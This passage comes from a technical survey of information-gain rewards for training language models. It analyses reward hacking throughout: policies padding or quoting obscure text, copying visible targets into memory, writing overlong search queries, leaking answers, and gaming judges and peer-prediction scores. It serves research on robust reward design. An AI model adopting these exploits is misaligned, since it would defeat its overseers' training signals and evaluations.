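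Giving the verifier the question both times would also close the loophole, because the echoed question would then have a prior uncertainty of about 0.10 and a gain near zero. However, dividing by such a small prior uncertainty leads to the problem in the last two rows.

In those rows, the verifier gives each token a probability of about 98% without the document. With the document, the probability is 99.8% in one case and 96% in the other. This difference is a negligible 0.038 nats per token under absolute gain, but 1.90 points under relative gain, almost as much as a correct answer. Text like this should be rare, since the opening words of a passage are usually hard to predict, but a long passage that the verifier has memorised could come close.

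### Clipping at −1

To limit extreme negative rewards, Yu and colleagues tried replacing any relative gain below −1 with −1. Some other measures of information are bounded by definition, but clipping keeps relative gain between −1 and 1 without changing its other values.

A single extreme value can weaken the training signal for a whole group. Suppose 8 of 16 attempts are correct, and every attempt has the right format and a relative gain of 0.9. The standard deviation of the total reward is 1, so correct attempts have an advantage 2 higher than wrong ones. If one wrong attempt instead quotes a near-certain sentence that the document contradicts, and its relative gain is −20, the standard deviation rises to 5.4. The difference in advantage between correct attempts and the other wrong ones then falls to 0.37. With clipping, the standard deviation would be about 1.2 and the difference about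 1.7.

Clipping relative gain at −1 also suits LongR's other rewards, because it prevents a wrong answer from outscoring a correct one in the same format. That could happen only if the correct attempt's relative gain were below −1.

Clipping raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LongBench v2 from 36.23% to 36.98%. That gain is about four questions out of 503, and is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.04 points between decoding seeds. Scores rose by 0.56 to 1.04 points in all five subsets, but the subsets divide the same questions twice, by difficulty and by length, so the five gains aren't independent. The result suggests that clipping does no harm. How much it could help depends on how often quotations scored below −1, which Yu and colleagues don't report.

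Clipping doesn't help when prior uncertainty is exactly zero, as they note, because the ratio is then undefined. It also leaves a near-certain sentence's score of 0.90 unchanged. Adding a constant to the denominator would fix both problems. With a constant of 0.5 nats, the two near-certain sentences in the table would score 0.03 and −0.04 instead of 0.90 and −1.00. But the relevant fact would fall to 0.75 and the copied serial number to 0.84, so the serial number's lead would grow from 0.02 to 0.09. A larger constant makes the reward behave more like absolute gain and favour obscure text more.

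## Bounded measures and tests with deliberate padding

Relative gain has a ceiling, but it still somewhat favors obscure text. The logarithm lets a single improbable text earn an enormous reward, so a more radical fix is to replace it. Some measures of shared information never exceed 1, however improbable the text is. This limits how much a policy can gain from obscurity, although an obscure quotation can still score highest. Experiments with deliberate padding suggest that, besides the measure, robustness depends at least as much on other choices, such as which text is scored and how it is cleaned beforehand.

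### Kullback–Leibler divergence and total variation

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and total variation distance both measure how much two probability distributions, P and Q, differ:

KL(P, Q) = Σ p(x) × log [p(x)/q(x)]

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, weighted by P. It has no upper limit, because the ratio keeps growing as q(x) approaches zero. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

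Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the rare one has a probability of 0.01 under P. The table shows how both measures change as that outcome's probability under Q falls.

| Probability of the rare outcome under Q | KL divergence in nats | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| 0.000001 | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| 0.000000000001 | 0.220 | 0.010 |

In the bottom row, the rare outcome adds 0.230 nats to the KL divergence and the common one subtracts 0.010. From the top row to the bottom, the KL divergence grows about sixteenfold. Total variation barely changes, because the rare outcome can never add more than its probability of 0.01.

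Mutual information is the KL divergence between P, the distribution of real pairs, in which each text appears with its own source, and Q, the distribution of shuffled pairs, in which texts and sources are matched at random. The log-ratio for one pair is its pointwise gain. Replacing KL divergence with total variation gives a version of mutual information with a maximum of 1. Total variation is bounded by definition, whereas LongR and IG-Search add limits to a score by clipping it, with IG-Search using a softer form.

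Total variation also measures how well a test can tell real pairs from shuffled ones. It is the largest possible gap between the share of real pairs and the share of shuffled pairs that a test labels as real. The best test labels a pair as real whenever its pointwise gain is positive, regardless of the gain's size. All four quotations from the supplier contract had positive gains, from 6 to 135 nats, so they would all get the same label. A quotation would earn nothing extra for being padded, obscure or more relevant.

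The bounded score, averaged over many contracts, can still rank obscure text first. Suppose one policy always quotes the notice clause, and 40% of other contracts share its wording. Another always quotes a serial number that appears in one contract in a million. The best test accepts every real pair in both cases, but it also accepts 40% of the shuffled pairs for the notice clause and almost none for the serial number. The bounded scores are therefore 0.6 and 1.0, compared with gains of 0.9 and 13.8 nats. The serial number still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from fifteenfold to less than twofold. The smaller lead might make no difference in GRPO. If GRPO compared two attempts with these scores and no other reward, dividing by the standard deviation would give them advantages of +1 and −1 under either measure.

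### Asking whether two texts share a source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, adapted this test to evaluate AI-generated text without reference answers. They show two responses to a language model, the overseer, and ask it whether both seem to come from the same source, such as the same news article. The score is the share of real pairs that the overseer recognises, plus the share of shuffled pairs it rejects, minus 1. The score can't exceed the true total variation, and it falls short if the overseer is worse than the best possible test.

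Their argument that the score resists gaming rests on the data processing inequality, a standard theorem. It implies that rewriting a text without consulting the source again can't increase the information it shares with another text about that source. The inequality holds for both ordinary mutual information and total variation, so it doesn't favor a bounded measure over an unbounded one. It also doesn't reward a policy for being concise, because cutting irrelevant material is a form of rewriting and so can't raise the true score.

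The argument for a bounded measure rests on a theorem that limits how much shared information an estimator can certify from a sample of N pairs. The theorem assumes that the distribution of responses is unknown beforehand and that the estimator uses only how often responses recur, not what they mean. Most rare responses then appear at most once, so the sample looks the same whether there are millions of them or vastly more. An estimator that must avoid overestimating in both cases can't report a high value. Except with probability at most its own error rate plus 1/k, it can certify no more than log(2kN²) nats of mutual information, or a total variation of 1 − 1/(2kN²).

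With k = 20 and 1,000 pairs, the ceiling is 17.5 nats for mutual information and almost exactly 1 for total variation. A million pairs would raise the mutual information ceiling only to 31.3 nats. The padded quotation from the supplier contract has a total gain of 135 nats, and certifying that much would take about 3 × 10²⁸ pairs.

This is a good reason to prefer total variation when no trusted model of the text is available. But a reward like LongR's takes its probabilities from a verifier, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also concerns what an estimator can certify, not whether a policy gains by padding.

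#### Results under attack

Robertson and Koyejo had GPT-4o-mini write responses under about 30 different instructions in each of ten domains (two translation, seven summarisation and one peer review). Some instructions asked for accurate work, and others for a change of style, deliberate distortion or minimal effort. The researchers then measured how often a pair of faithful responses outscored a pair in which one response was distorted or low-effort. This is the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The total variation score had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.77 for translations and summaries, but only 0.54 for peer reviews.

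They tried four attacks on summaries of Reddit posts. Each attack roughly preserved the meaning but added a surface pattern, such as altered letter case, formatting tags, regularly spaced markers or a fixed string of padding. The comparison included two unbounded scores based on log-probabilities. One estimates mutual information directly. The other, generative peer prediction, scores one response by how probable it makes another. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this second score. The last row of the table is a model that sees the source when it judges quality.

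| Score | AUC without attack | AUC under the four attacks | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Mutual information | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Generative peer prediction | 0.64 | 0.56 to 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Judge with the source | 0.66 | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.04 |

Total variation had the highest AUC under every attack, while the AUC of a judge without the source fell to chance level (0.46 to 0.51). The paper's abstract gives a range of 0.70 to 0.77 for total variation under attack, slightly higher than the figures for the attacked summaries. Those figures come from this one dataset.

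However, total variation lost about as much AUC as the judge and generative peer prediction did, so it stayed ahead mainly because its AUC was higher to begin with. Robertson and Koyejo also measured the gap between good and bad responses in standard deviations. On average, the attacks shrank this gap by 1.5 for total variation and 2.1 for mutual information, but by only 0.2 for generative peer prediction, which is unbounded.

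The scores also differ in model and method. For total variation, GPT-4o-mini answered a question about each pair, while the unbounded scores used log-probabilities from Llama 3.3 70B. Robertson and Koyejo repeated the total variation test with Llama in two domains, without attacks. On medical summaries, the gap between good and bad responses was 6.7 standard deviations for total variation and 2.0 for mutual information. On a small sample of literary translations, the gaps were 1.9 and 2.7. To isolate the effect of the bound, someone would have to apply it to the same log-probabilities and repeat the attacks.

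All four attacks raised the average total variation score, by 0.03 for padding and up to 0.11 for inserted markers. Bounding a measure limits such inflation but does not prevent it.

The study offers even less evidence about obscure text. Its good-faith styles include summaries full of technical jargon, so a score that favoured jargon would do no worse at separating good responses from bad ones. The researchers also didn't test a model that adds as much detail from the source as possible, useful or not, as a policy does when it quotes irrelevant serial numbers. They acknowledge that this attack could raise the score while making the text worse, and that bounding the score doesn't by itself prevent manipulated rankings.

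The peer-review results show that detecting a shared source can be very different from measuring quality. Faithful AI-written reviews averaged 0.90 and low-effort ones 0.89, while real reviews by human experts averaged 0.82. In a follow-up paper, *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, Robertson (2025) found that only 2% to 3% of total variation scores reached the limits of −1 or 1, so the bound rarely hides differences between responses. But peer reviews remained difficult, with each instruction's average score separating faithful from problematic instructions at an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.97 for medical summaries.

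### Predicting one review from another

An unbounded score can resist padding if it measures the probability of a text other than the padded one. Generative peer prediction, for example, scores a review x of a paper by log p(y|x), where y is another reviewer's review of the same paper. The GEM metric in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) also subtracts log p(y), which makes it the total gain. For any given y, the subtraction changes every reviewer's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

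In both methods, the review under evaluation, x, is the context, and the sum runs over the tokens of the other review, y. Adding filler to x therefore adds no terms to the sum. Filler can raise the score only by making y easier to predict, for example because both reviewers use the same stock phrases.

To remove such similarities, Xu and colleagues have GPT-4o rewrite every review as a list of short judgments, each starting with a phrase such as "The reviewer criticizes". The lists leave out details of the paper's topic and methods. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then computes the probabilities from these lists.

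They tested GEM on reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. For the padding test, they added the same introductory sentences to each section of every review, along with a one-line summary of the strengths and weaknesses the review already listed. The table gives the change in average score, in standard deviations, after this and five other alterations. GEM-S is a variant that also takes the paper's abstract into account, and the judge is GPT-4o, which saw the full paper.

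| Alteration | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler added | −0.063 | −0.070 | +0.105 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | −0.058 | −0.046 | +0.187 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | −0.107 | −0.114 | +0.104 |
| Every other sentence deleted | −0.401 | −0.409 | −1.290 |
| Deleted sentences replaced with filler | −0.308 | −0.206 | −0.417 |
| Review written from the abstract alone | −0.191 | −0.566 | +0.715 |

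Padding and rephrasing raised the judge's scores but slightly lowered GEM's. The judge was much better at detecting missing sentences, and its scores also correlated best with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews (0.54, compared with 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S). It failed worst on fictitious reviews written by a model that had read only the abstract, rating them well above the human reviews they replaced.

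GEM's resistance to padding depends heavily on the rewriting step. When Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 90B for the rewriting instead of GPT-4o, filler raised the GEM score by 0.138 and the GEM-S score by 0.112, both larger increases than it had caused in the judge's score. Perhaps the weaker model turned some of the filler into extra judgments. GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades also fell, to 0.27. The formula was the same in both experiments, so it doesn't protect against padding on its own. Results for a version of GEM without rewriting could have shown the effect of this step directly, but the published table gives the same three figures for that version in the deletion and padding tests, so at least one set is probably an error.

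The comparison with GPT-4o is also dated. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five more recent judges, using a bias score on which zero means no preference for expanded answers. Three judges favoured the longer versions, with scores of 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly penalised them, at −0.12. All four were good at recognising answers that had been cut short, so the first three didn't favour filler simply because they couldn't recognise a complete answer.

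A detailed marking scheme may help more than a different formula. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges scored answers against a list of criteria. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, apparently because they met more of the criteria. But one family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, and their average scores were almost equal (0.875 and 0.868). Padding tests that add only filler can separate the effect of length from that of content. *WarrantScore* (2026) applies such a test to other metrics for peer reviews, by comparing original reviews with wordier versions of the same content.

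### Conditioning on a synopsis

Two reviews of the same paper share a lot of information that anyone could get from the abstract. GEM-S removes it by giving the model a synopsis z in both calculations:

GEM-S = log p(y|x, z) − log p(y|z)

A review that only restates the synopsis adds nothing to the prediction of y, so it should score about zero. Lu and colleagues prove a version of this for generative peer prediction. If a careless review contains exactly the useful information in the synopsis, then it scores no higher than a blank page after conditioning on the synopsis, while the guaranteed gap between careful and careless reviews stays the same. The proof requires the model's probabilities to be close to the true ones, which they call a strong assumption. In their experiments on conference reviews from 2020, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, and GPT-4's scored higher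 than GPT-3.5's. Conditioning on the abstract penalised the AI-written reviews more.

Information in the synopsis can account for most of a score. Xu and colleagues had 20 models review papers, and GPT-4o's reviews averaged 20.1 under GEM. The average fell to 7.6 with the abstract as the synopsis, and to 2.8 when the synopsis also listed the strengths and weaknesses that each paper's authors had stated. Several large models beat the human average under the first two measures, but human reviewers came first under the third. Much of the models' lead probably came from repeating the authors' own assessments, which human reviewers tend to leave out.

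The same idea would remove some padding from a reward for quotations, since a good synopsis makes standard boilerplate easier to predict. However, it could make the preference for obscure text worse, because conditioning removes what is easy to guess from the synopsis, and irrelevant details are often the hardest to guess. In the supplier contract, the relevant fact had a total gain of 45 nats and the irrelevant serial number had 92. If a synopsis mentions the notice period and supplies 25 of the 45 nats, the fact keeps only 20. No sensible synopsis lists serial numbers, so the serial number keeps all 92. Its gain is then more than four times that of the relevant fact, up from about twice.

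### Training on a peer-prediction score

Most of these tests compare finished texts, and a score that holds up under a few prepared alterations might still be gamed by a policy that learns from thousands of attempts. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) trained a model on such a score. Several copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered each question, and each answer's score was the total amount by which it improved predictions of the other copies' answers. A 135-million-parameter model supplied the probabilities for those predictions.

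The researchers first damaged the Llama model by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. The result is encouraging evidence about honesty, but the pairs came from existing answers, so the policy could not generate longer or stranger answers, be rewarded for them and shift further in that direction, as it could with GRPO.

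Their guarantee of honesty for models with differing beliefs also assumes a limit on pointwise mutual information, the quantity that obscure text inflates. The number of participating models it requires grows with this limit. Suppose the limit and a related term for disagreement between models total 100 nats, and answers can be up to about 1,000 characters long. Keeping the benefit of lying below 1 nat would then require about 8 million models. The training experiment used four, so the guarantee does not support its results.

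A larger verifier did not make the score more reliable. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a verifier of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak verifier relies more on the answer it is given because it can't work out the solution itself, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

The score is also vulnerable when several models share a bad habit. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter verifier, deceptive answers scored worse than honest ones when only one participant was deceptive, but better when two or three were. Similarly, policies trained from the same starting model could all learn to cite obscure details, and each policy's answers would then make the others' easier to predict.

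## Scoring a fixed answer instead of the model's own text

A policy can't make the scored text longer or more obscure if somebody else wrote it. Suppose the verifier scores a reference answer y, and the policy controls only the context c, such as search results or a chain of reasoning. The total gain is then log p(y|c) − log p(y), which can't exceed −log p(y), the surprisal of the answer.

In the supplier contract, the answer might be "thirty days", with a surprisal of 6 nats. A policy that finds the notice clause can earn a reward of almost 6 nats. One that copies the equipment list earns almost nothing, however many serial numbers it includes, because they don't make "thirty days" easier to predict.

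A fixed target also makes most of the earlier corrections unnecessary. Every attempt at a question shares the same answer, so log p(y), the answer's length and its prior uncertainty are constants within a GRPO group. Subtracting a constant from every reward, or dividing every reward by a positive constant, doesn't change the advantages. If the gain is the only reward, then total gain, absolute gain, relative gain and the plain log-probability of the answer all train the policy in the same way. The choice matters only when the method adds the gain to another reward or when the baseline differs between attempts.

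### Reasoning that predicts the next token

The fixed target can also be ordinary text. In *On Reward Functions for Self-Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Foster, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked for a reward that would let a model learn to reason from such text. Their reward, Reasoning Advantage, helped with questions that have free-form answers. For general text, they used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from outputs generated beforehand, and concluded that future work should try more powerful algorithms that explore new reasoning during training.

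RLP, released in October 2025, does generate new reasoning throughout training. The policy reads the start of a document, writes a chain of reasoning c, and then predicts the next token, x. The reward is

r(c) = log p(x|text so far, c) − log p̄(x|text so far)

The first probability comes from the policy, and the second, p̄, comes from a slowly changing copy of the policy that predicts the same token without reasoning. After each training step, each weight in the copy becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the policy's value.

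Rare words still offer more reward, but the policy can't choose them because the researchers pick one token at random from each document. The policy also writes its reasoning before it sees the token, so if it names the token there, it has made a correct prediction rather than leaked the answer.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues made the copy lag behind the policy partly to prevent reward hacking. They argue that without a lag the reward would shrink towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies, while with a frozen copy the policy would drift too far from it. In the published algorithm, though, the baseline p̄ has no effect on what the policy learns. The algorithm samples several chains for the same token and subtracts their mean reward, which cancels p̄ because it is the same for every chain.

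The results suggest that training with this reward teaches the model something useful. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RLP on a billion tokens of general text, and its average on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3 to 36.0. A policy that had only learned a trick for predicting tokens would be unlikely to improve on these tests. Ordinary next-token training on the same text raised the average only to 30.9. After both models received the same further training, the RLP model still led by 42.5 to 39.9.

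### A separate gain for each search

IG-Search, released in April 2026, uses a fixed target to train a policy that looks things up. The policy thinks, sends a query to a search engine, receives three passages from Wikipedia and summarises them. It can do this up to five times before it answers. The target is the reference answer, y, and each search has its own gain:

gain = [log p(y|real results) − average of log p(y|random results)]/number of tokens in y

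To get the random results, the researchers replace the search's passages and summary with those from searches for other questions in the same training batch. They do this three times and average the log-probabilities. Everything before that search stays the same, and the policy itself acts as the verifier.

One example question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. The first search finds a passage on Wilhelm Wundt that also names his father, Maximilian. The average log-probability of "Maximilian Wundt" is −3.59 nats per token with random passages and −2.07 with the retrieved ones, so the search gains 1.52. A second search confirms the name and gains another 0.74.

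Adding passages to the context makes it longer and changes its layout, which can change the answer's probability even if the passages are irrelevant. Random passages have about the same length and layout as the real results, so comparing the two cancels out most of this effect. Comparing the real results with an empty context would be simpler but would not cancel it out.

The researchers compared four baselines by exact match, the share of answers that match the reference apart from case, punctuation and articles. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 0.430 across seven question-answering benchmarks when the baseline used random passages and summaries, and 0.428 when only the passages were random. It averaged 0.414 when the baseline used the search engine's lowest-ranked results for the same query, which still overlap with the topic. It averaged 0.403 with an empty baseline, the same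 as with no gain reward.

The baseline matters in IG-Search, unlike in RLP, because IG-Search adds each gain directly to the advantage without first comparing it with the gains of other attempts. If having any passages at all raised the answer's log-probability by 0.8 nats per token, an empty baseline would add 0.8 to the gain of every search, even those that found nothing useful.

### The long-query exploit and other adjustments

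Even with a fixed answer, the policy in IG-Search found a way to benefit from length. The method adds a bonus to the advantage of every token in a search query:

bonus per token = 0.3 × gain/number of tokens in the query

A search with a gain of 1.5 therefore gets a total bonus of 0.45, whether the query has 5 tokens or 50. Without the division, every token would get 0.45, so the short query would total 2.25 and the long one 22.5. When the researchers removed the division, the policy wrote abnormally long queries and its average score fell to 0.408. They don't report how long the queries became. The surprisal of the answer still limited the gain, but the total bonus was now also proportional to the length of the query, which the policy wrote itself.

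IG-Search makes three more adjustments to the gain before computing the bonus.

Gains between −0.5 and 0.5 count as zero. This dead zone removes noise from questions the policy can already answer. For example, a sensible search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed had a gain of −0.24, because the passages mentioned 1887 as well as 1889, which slightly lowered the policy's confidence in 1889. The dead zone covered 36% of searches early in training and 28% at the end.

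Any remaining negative gains are scaled down to a tenth of their size. When they were left at full size, the policy learned to avoid searching and dropped to about one search per attempt, while the normal version settled at about 1.85. This was the most damaging change tested, and the policy did worse than with no gain reward.

Soft clipping compresses gains above 3 nats per token logarithmically. A gain of 10 becomes 3 + log 8, or 5.08, so extreme values keep their order but have less influence.

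| Version of IG-Search, 3B model | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.430 |
| Without soft clipping | 0.420 |
| Without the dead zone | 0.416 |
| Without division by query length | 0.408 |
| Without any gain reward | 0.403 |
| With negative gains at full strength | 0.391 |

Across three training seeds, the standard deviation was 0.005 for the full method and 0.008 for AutoRefine, the method it extends. The ablations were probably single runs, so the 0.010 drop without soft clipping could be partly due to chance. The 0.022 drop from long queries is harder to explain by chance.

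AutoRefine averaged 0.405, and the strongest competitor, GiGPO, averaged 0.421. GiGPO's average depends heavily on a benchmark with only 125 questions, where it scored 0.641 to IG-Search's 0.424. IG-Search leads on the other six benchmarks. With 7-billion-parameter models, the averages were 0.479 and 0.472. IG-Search beat AutoRefine by 2.1 to 3.5 points at four model sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and each training step took only about 6.4% longer. The gain also provides a training signal when all five attempts at a question fail, which happened for about 58% of questions at the start of training and 10% at the end.

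#### Could the policy profit from extra searches?

Shrinking negative gains makes risky searches more attractive. A search that is equally likely to gain 1 nat or lose 1 nat has an average reward of zero, but shrinking the loss to 0.1 raises the average to (1 − 0.1)/2, or 0.45. Repeating a successful search can also earn a reward. The second search in the Wundt example gained 0.74 even though the first search had already found the answer, because its results were compared with random passages.

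IGPO, an earlier method, doesn't have this weakness. As *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) describes it, IGPO rewards each turn for the rise in the answer's log-probability since the previous turn. These rises add up to the final value minus the starting value, so extra turns can't increase the total by themselves. The IG-Search researchers object that IGPO's gain mixes the effects of reasoning, querying and retrieval. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) used the same kind of gain to check another reward, feedback from a teacher model, and found that 47.6% of the feedback went to the final turn, which added no information.

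The IG-Search policy doesn't seem to have learned to make unnecessary searches. On questions that need one fact, it averaged 1.3 searches, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine. A second search on these questions gained an average of 0.24 nats per token, which is inside the dead zone. On questions that need several facts, it averaged 2.4 searches, about as many as AutoRefine.

### The target also has to be hidden

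A fixed target is easy to exploit if the policy can see it. InfoMem normally rewards the policy's final memory of a long text for making the reference answer more predictable. InfoMem also tried scoring the user's question instead, on the reasoning that a useful memory should be related to the question. But the policy could read the question, and it quickly learned to copy it into its memory.

This version did worse than normal InfoMem on all four benchmarks. Its accuracy was 8.0%, compared with 12.8% for normal InfoMem, on a test of memory for long conversations, and it scored 26.2, compared with 36.8, on questions about long synthetic documents. When the target was the answer, almost no memories repeated the question. LongR's reward also has a loophole for echoed questions, and the policy in the InfoMem experiment learned to exploit a similar one.

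If the model can see the target, the reward can also favor obscure text again. Hongler and Emil (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, describe a game in which the player reads a text s and writes a short prompt t. The score is log p(s|t), so the player should write something like a very good summary. But they point out that if the text contains rare enough combinations of words, a player can win by repeating improbable tokens from it.

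Suppose the fixed target is the entire supplier contract, and the policy writes a 20-token summary. Copying the serial number into the summary would make the contract about 92 nats less surprising, compared with about 45 for the notice clause. The policy can still choose which part of the target to make predictable, and it earns the most reward for the obscure parts.

Hongler and Emil suggest banning prompts that share any words with the text. This prevents literal copying, but it also excludes names that a good summary may need. RLP and the search methods avoid the problem by hiding the target until the policy has finished writing.

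### Stating the answer without supporting it

A policy that can't see the reference answer may still guess it. If the answer is thirty days, a memory containing only the sentence "The notice period is thirty days" makes it about as predictable as the real clause would, even if the policy made the sentence up. The gain measures how strongly the context points to the answer, so an unsupported assertion can earn a high gain.

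*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) treats a large gain as a warning sign for this reason. It trains one model, the refiner, to rewrite questions so that a second model can solve them more easily. The refiner could cheat by working out the answer and putting it in the rewritten question. To discourage this, a judge model computes the answer's perplexity before and after the rewrite, and the refiner loses reward if the ratio of the first to the second is too high. The logarithm of this ratio is essentially the absolute gain of the answer, so a ratio limit of 5, for instance, would penalise any gain above about 1.61 nats per token. Such a limit doesn't distinguish a leaked answer from an unusually helpful rewrite, but it caps the benefit of leaking.

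InfoMem tested whether the gain can be used to distinguish supporting evidence from misleading evidence. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote two altered versions of a supporting passage, keeping the topic and style but changing the crucial facts so that they no longer supported the correct answer. InfoMem then ranked the three passages by how much each raised the answer's log-probability. It measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the original passage always comes first and about 0.61 for random ranking. The gain scored 0.977, compared with 0.792 for the best measure based on the model's attention and 0.727 for the best measure of text similarity.

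This is good evidence that the gain detects when the right answer is missing. The test was somewhat favourable, because it used only questions that the model got wrong without the passage and right with it. It also didn't cover contexts that give the right answer with invented evidence. Testing that would require comparing the real passage with a false one that leads to the same answer.

InfoMem rewards the gain only for attempts with a correct final answer, much as CTRL-RAG's combined reward does. Training was stable with this restriction, but when the researchers rewarded the gain only for failed attempts, or for all attempts, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. They suggest that the memories from failed attempts become noisier as training goes on.

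The restriction also keeps the gain from outweighing correctness. The method standardises the gains of the successful attempts in a group of eight, multiplies them by 0.2 and adds them to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A group that contains a failure has at most seven successes, so no standardised gain can be below −2.45. A success therefore earns at least 0.51, while a failure earns 0. If only one attempt succeeds, the method uses its raw gain, which would have to be below −5 nats per token for the success to score lower than a failure. But a correct guess with no evidence still passes the test, and it may get a higher gain than a careful memory that includes qualifications. The researchers acknowledge a similar risk that the policy could drop important qualifications in favour of text strongly associated with the expected answer.

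InfoMem beat training on correctness alone on all four benchmarks, for example scoring 12.8% versus 10.0% on long conversations and 19.5% versus 16.4% on questions about collections of documents. The experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 512 training examples, so they provide little evidence about what a stronger policy might learn to exploit.

### Probability or log-probability?

The logarithm gives improbable text a high maximum reward, which causes trouble when the policy chooses the text but can be useful when the target is fixed. Suppose better reasoning raises the probability of every token in a 100-token answer from 0.5 to 0.6. The log-probability rises by 18.2 nats, but the probability of the whole answer only goes from about 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²², so a reward based on probability would barely change.

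In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. The policy writes a chain of reasoning, and its reward is either the probability or the log-probability of the reference answer after that reasoning. They don't subtract the answer's prior log-probability, but it would cancel out because they compare each chain with others for the same question. Their method also trains the policy directly to predict the reference answer.

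The table shows results for the Llama model on mathematics problems with short answers and on long proofs. Lower perplexity is better.

| Llama model | Before training | Correctness reward | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers: correct | 17.1% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 43.3% |
| Short answers: perplexity | 67.3 | 13.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Short answers: reasoning tokens | 327 | 321 | 314 | 299 |
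| Proofs: perplexity | 3.62 | Not used | 3.62 | 3.04 |
| Proofs: reasoning tokens | 474 | Not used | 470 | 9 |

On short answers, all three rewards led to similar accuracy when the model always chose the most probable next token. When it sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the model trained with the log-probability reward got 34.7% right, compared with 41.4% for the one trained with the probability reward. The log-probability reward heavily penalises assigning the right answer a very low probability, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers.

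On proofs, the probability reward taught the Llama model almost nothing, as expected from the arithmetic. The log-probability reward lowered the perplexity to 3.04, but the model stopped reasoning, leaving only nine tokens, little more than the formatting. Ordinary training on the proofs without any reasoning reached the same perplexity. With short answers, the reasoning also became shorter at first but then recovered.

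Kwiatkowski and colleagues found a partial explanation in the untrained models. They generated 1,000 chains of reasoning for each of 100 problems. Within each problem, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer chains, so training on differences between chains favoured short ones from the start. The correlation didn't appear with probabilities because most were too close to zero to show it.

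Penalising short reasoning and keeping the policy closer to the original model both kept the reasoning longer but made the proofs harder to predict. In another experiment, the model was first trained to predict answers that followed reasoning. The reasoning then stabilised at 100 to 200 tokens, but the result still only matched ordinary training. The paper notes that earlier work beat ordinary training with a related reward after training for about ten times as long.

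Scoring a fixed answer removes the incentive to pad the scored text, but the length of the reasoning can still change for reasons unrelated to its quality. In this experiment the policy stopped producing reasoning, whereas the usual problem is excessive length.

### What a fixed target costs

Most of these methods need a reference answer for every training question. This adds no extra work when a method already uses one to check correctness, as LongR does, but many open-ended tasks don't have one. IG-Search suggests using the most common answer among the policy's own attempts instead. The policy would then have some control over the target again, and attempts that agreed on a wrong answer could earn a reward for supporting it. RLP can use any text, but many tokens in a corpus aren't particularly important to predict.

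Long reference answers raise another problem, because only some of their tokens depend on the reasoning. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) studies how to combine the likelihoods of hundreds of answer tokens into one reward that reflects the quality of the reasoning. Answers also usually have more than one good wording. Hu and colleagues avoid depending on exact wording by scoring a group of equivalent answers, but they have to sample many answers to estimate the group's probability.

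The largest possible gain also varies between questions. In IG-Search's Eiffel Tower example, the policy gave "1889" a log-probability of −0.18 with random passages, so even perfect search results could add only 0.18 nats per token, and the dead zone would set that gain to zero. "Maximilian Wundt" started at −3.59, so a search for it could gain up to 3.59. InfoMem standardises gains within each question to remove such differences. Without this step, scores fell on all four benchmarks, including from 19.5% to 16.1% on questions about collections of documents.

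IG-Search doesn't standardise its gains, so a good query about an obscure fact gets a larger bonus than an equally good query about a well-known one. The policy can't exploit this because it doesn't choose the training questions. But whoever chooses them also determines, perhaps unintentionally, how much of the training signal comes from obscure answers.

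## Rewarding uncertainty or certainty by itself

An information gain is one uncertainty minus another. Some training methods use only one of the two terms, so they reward a model either for text that is hard to predict or for text that is easy to predict. Both kinds of reward have been tried, and both can lead to long, useless text.

### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Rewards for surprise come from work on agents that explore mazes and video games. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never find it, so researchers also reward it for seeing something unexpected. The agent trains a predictor of what it will observe next, and this extra reward is the predictor's error. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, writes that his first version of this method, from 1990, relied on the implicit and optimistic assumption that the predictor will improve wherever its error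 is high.

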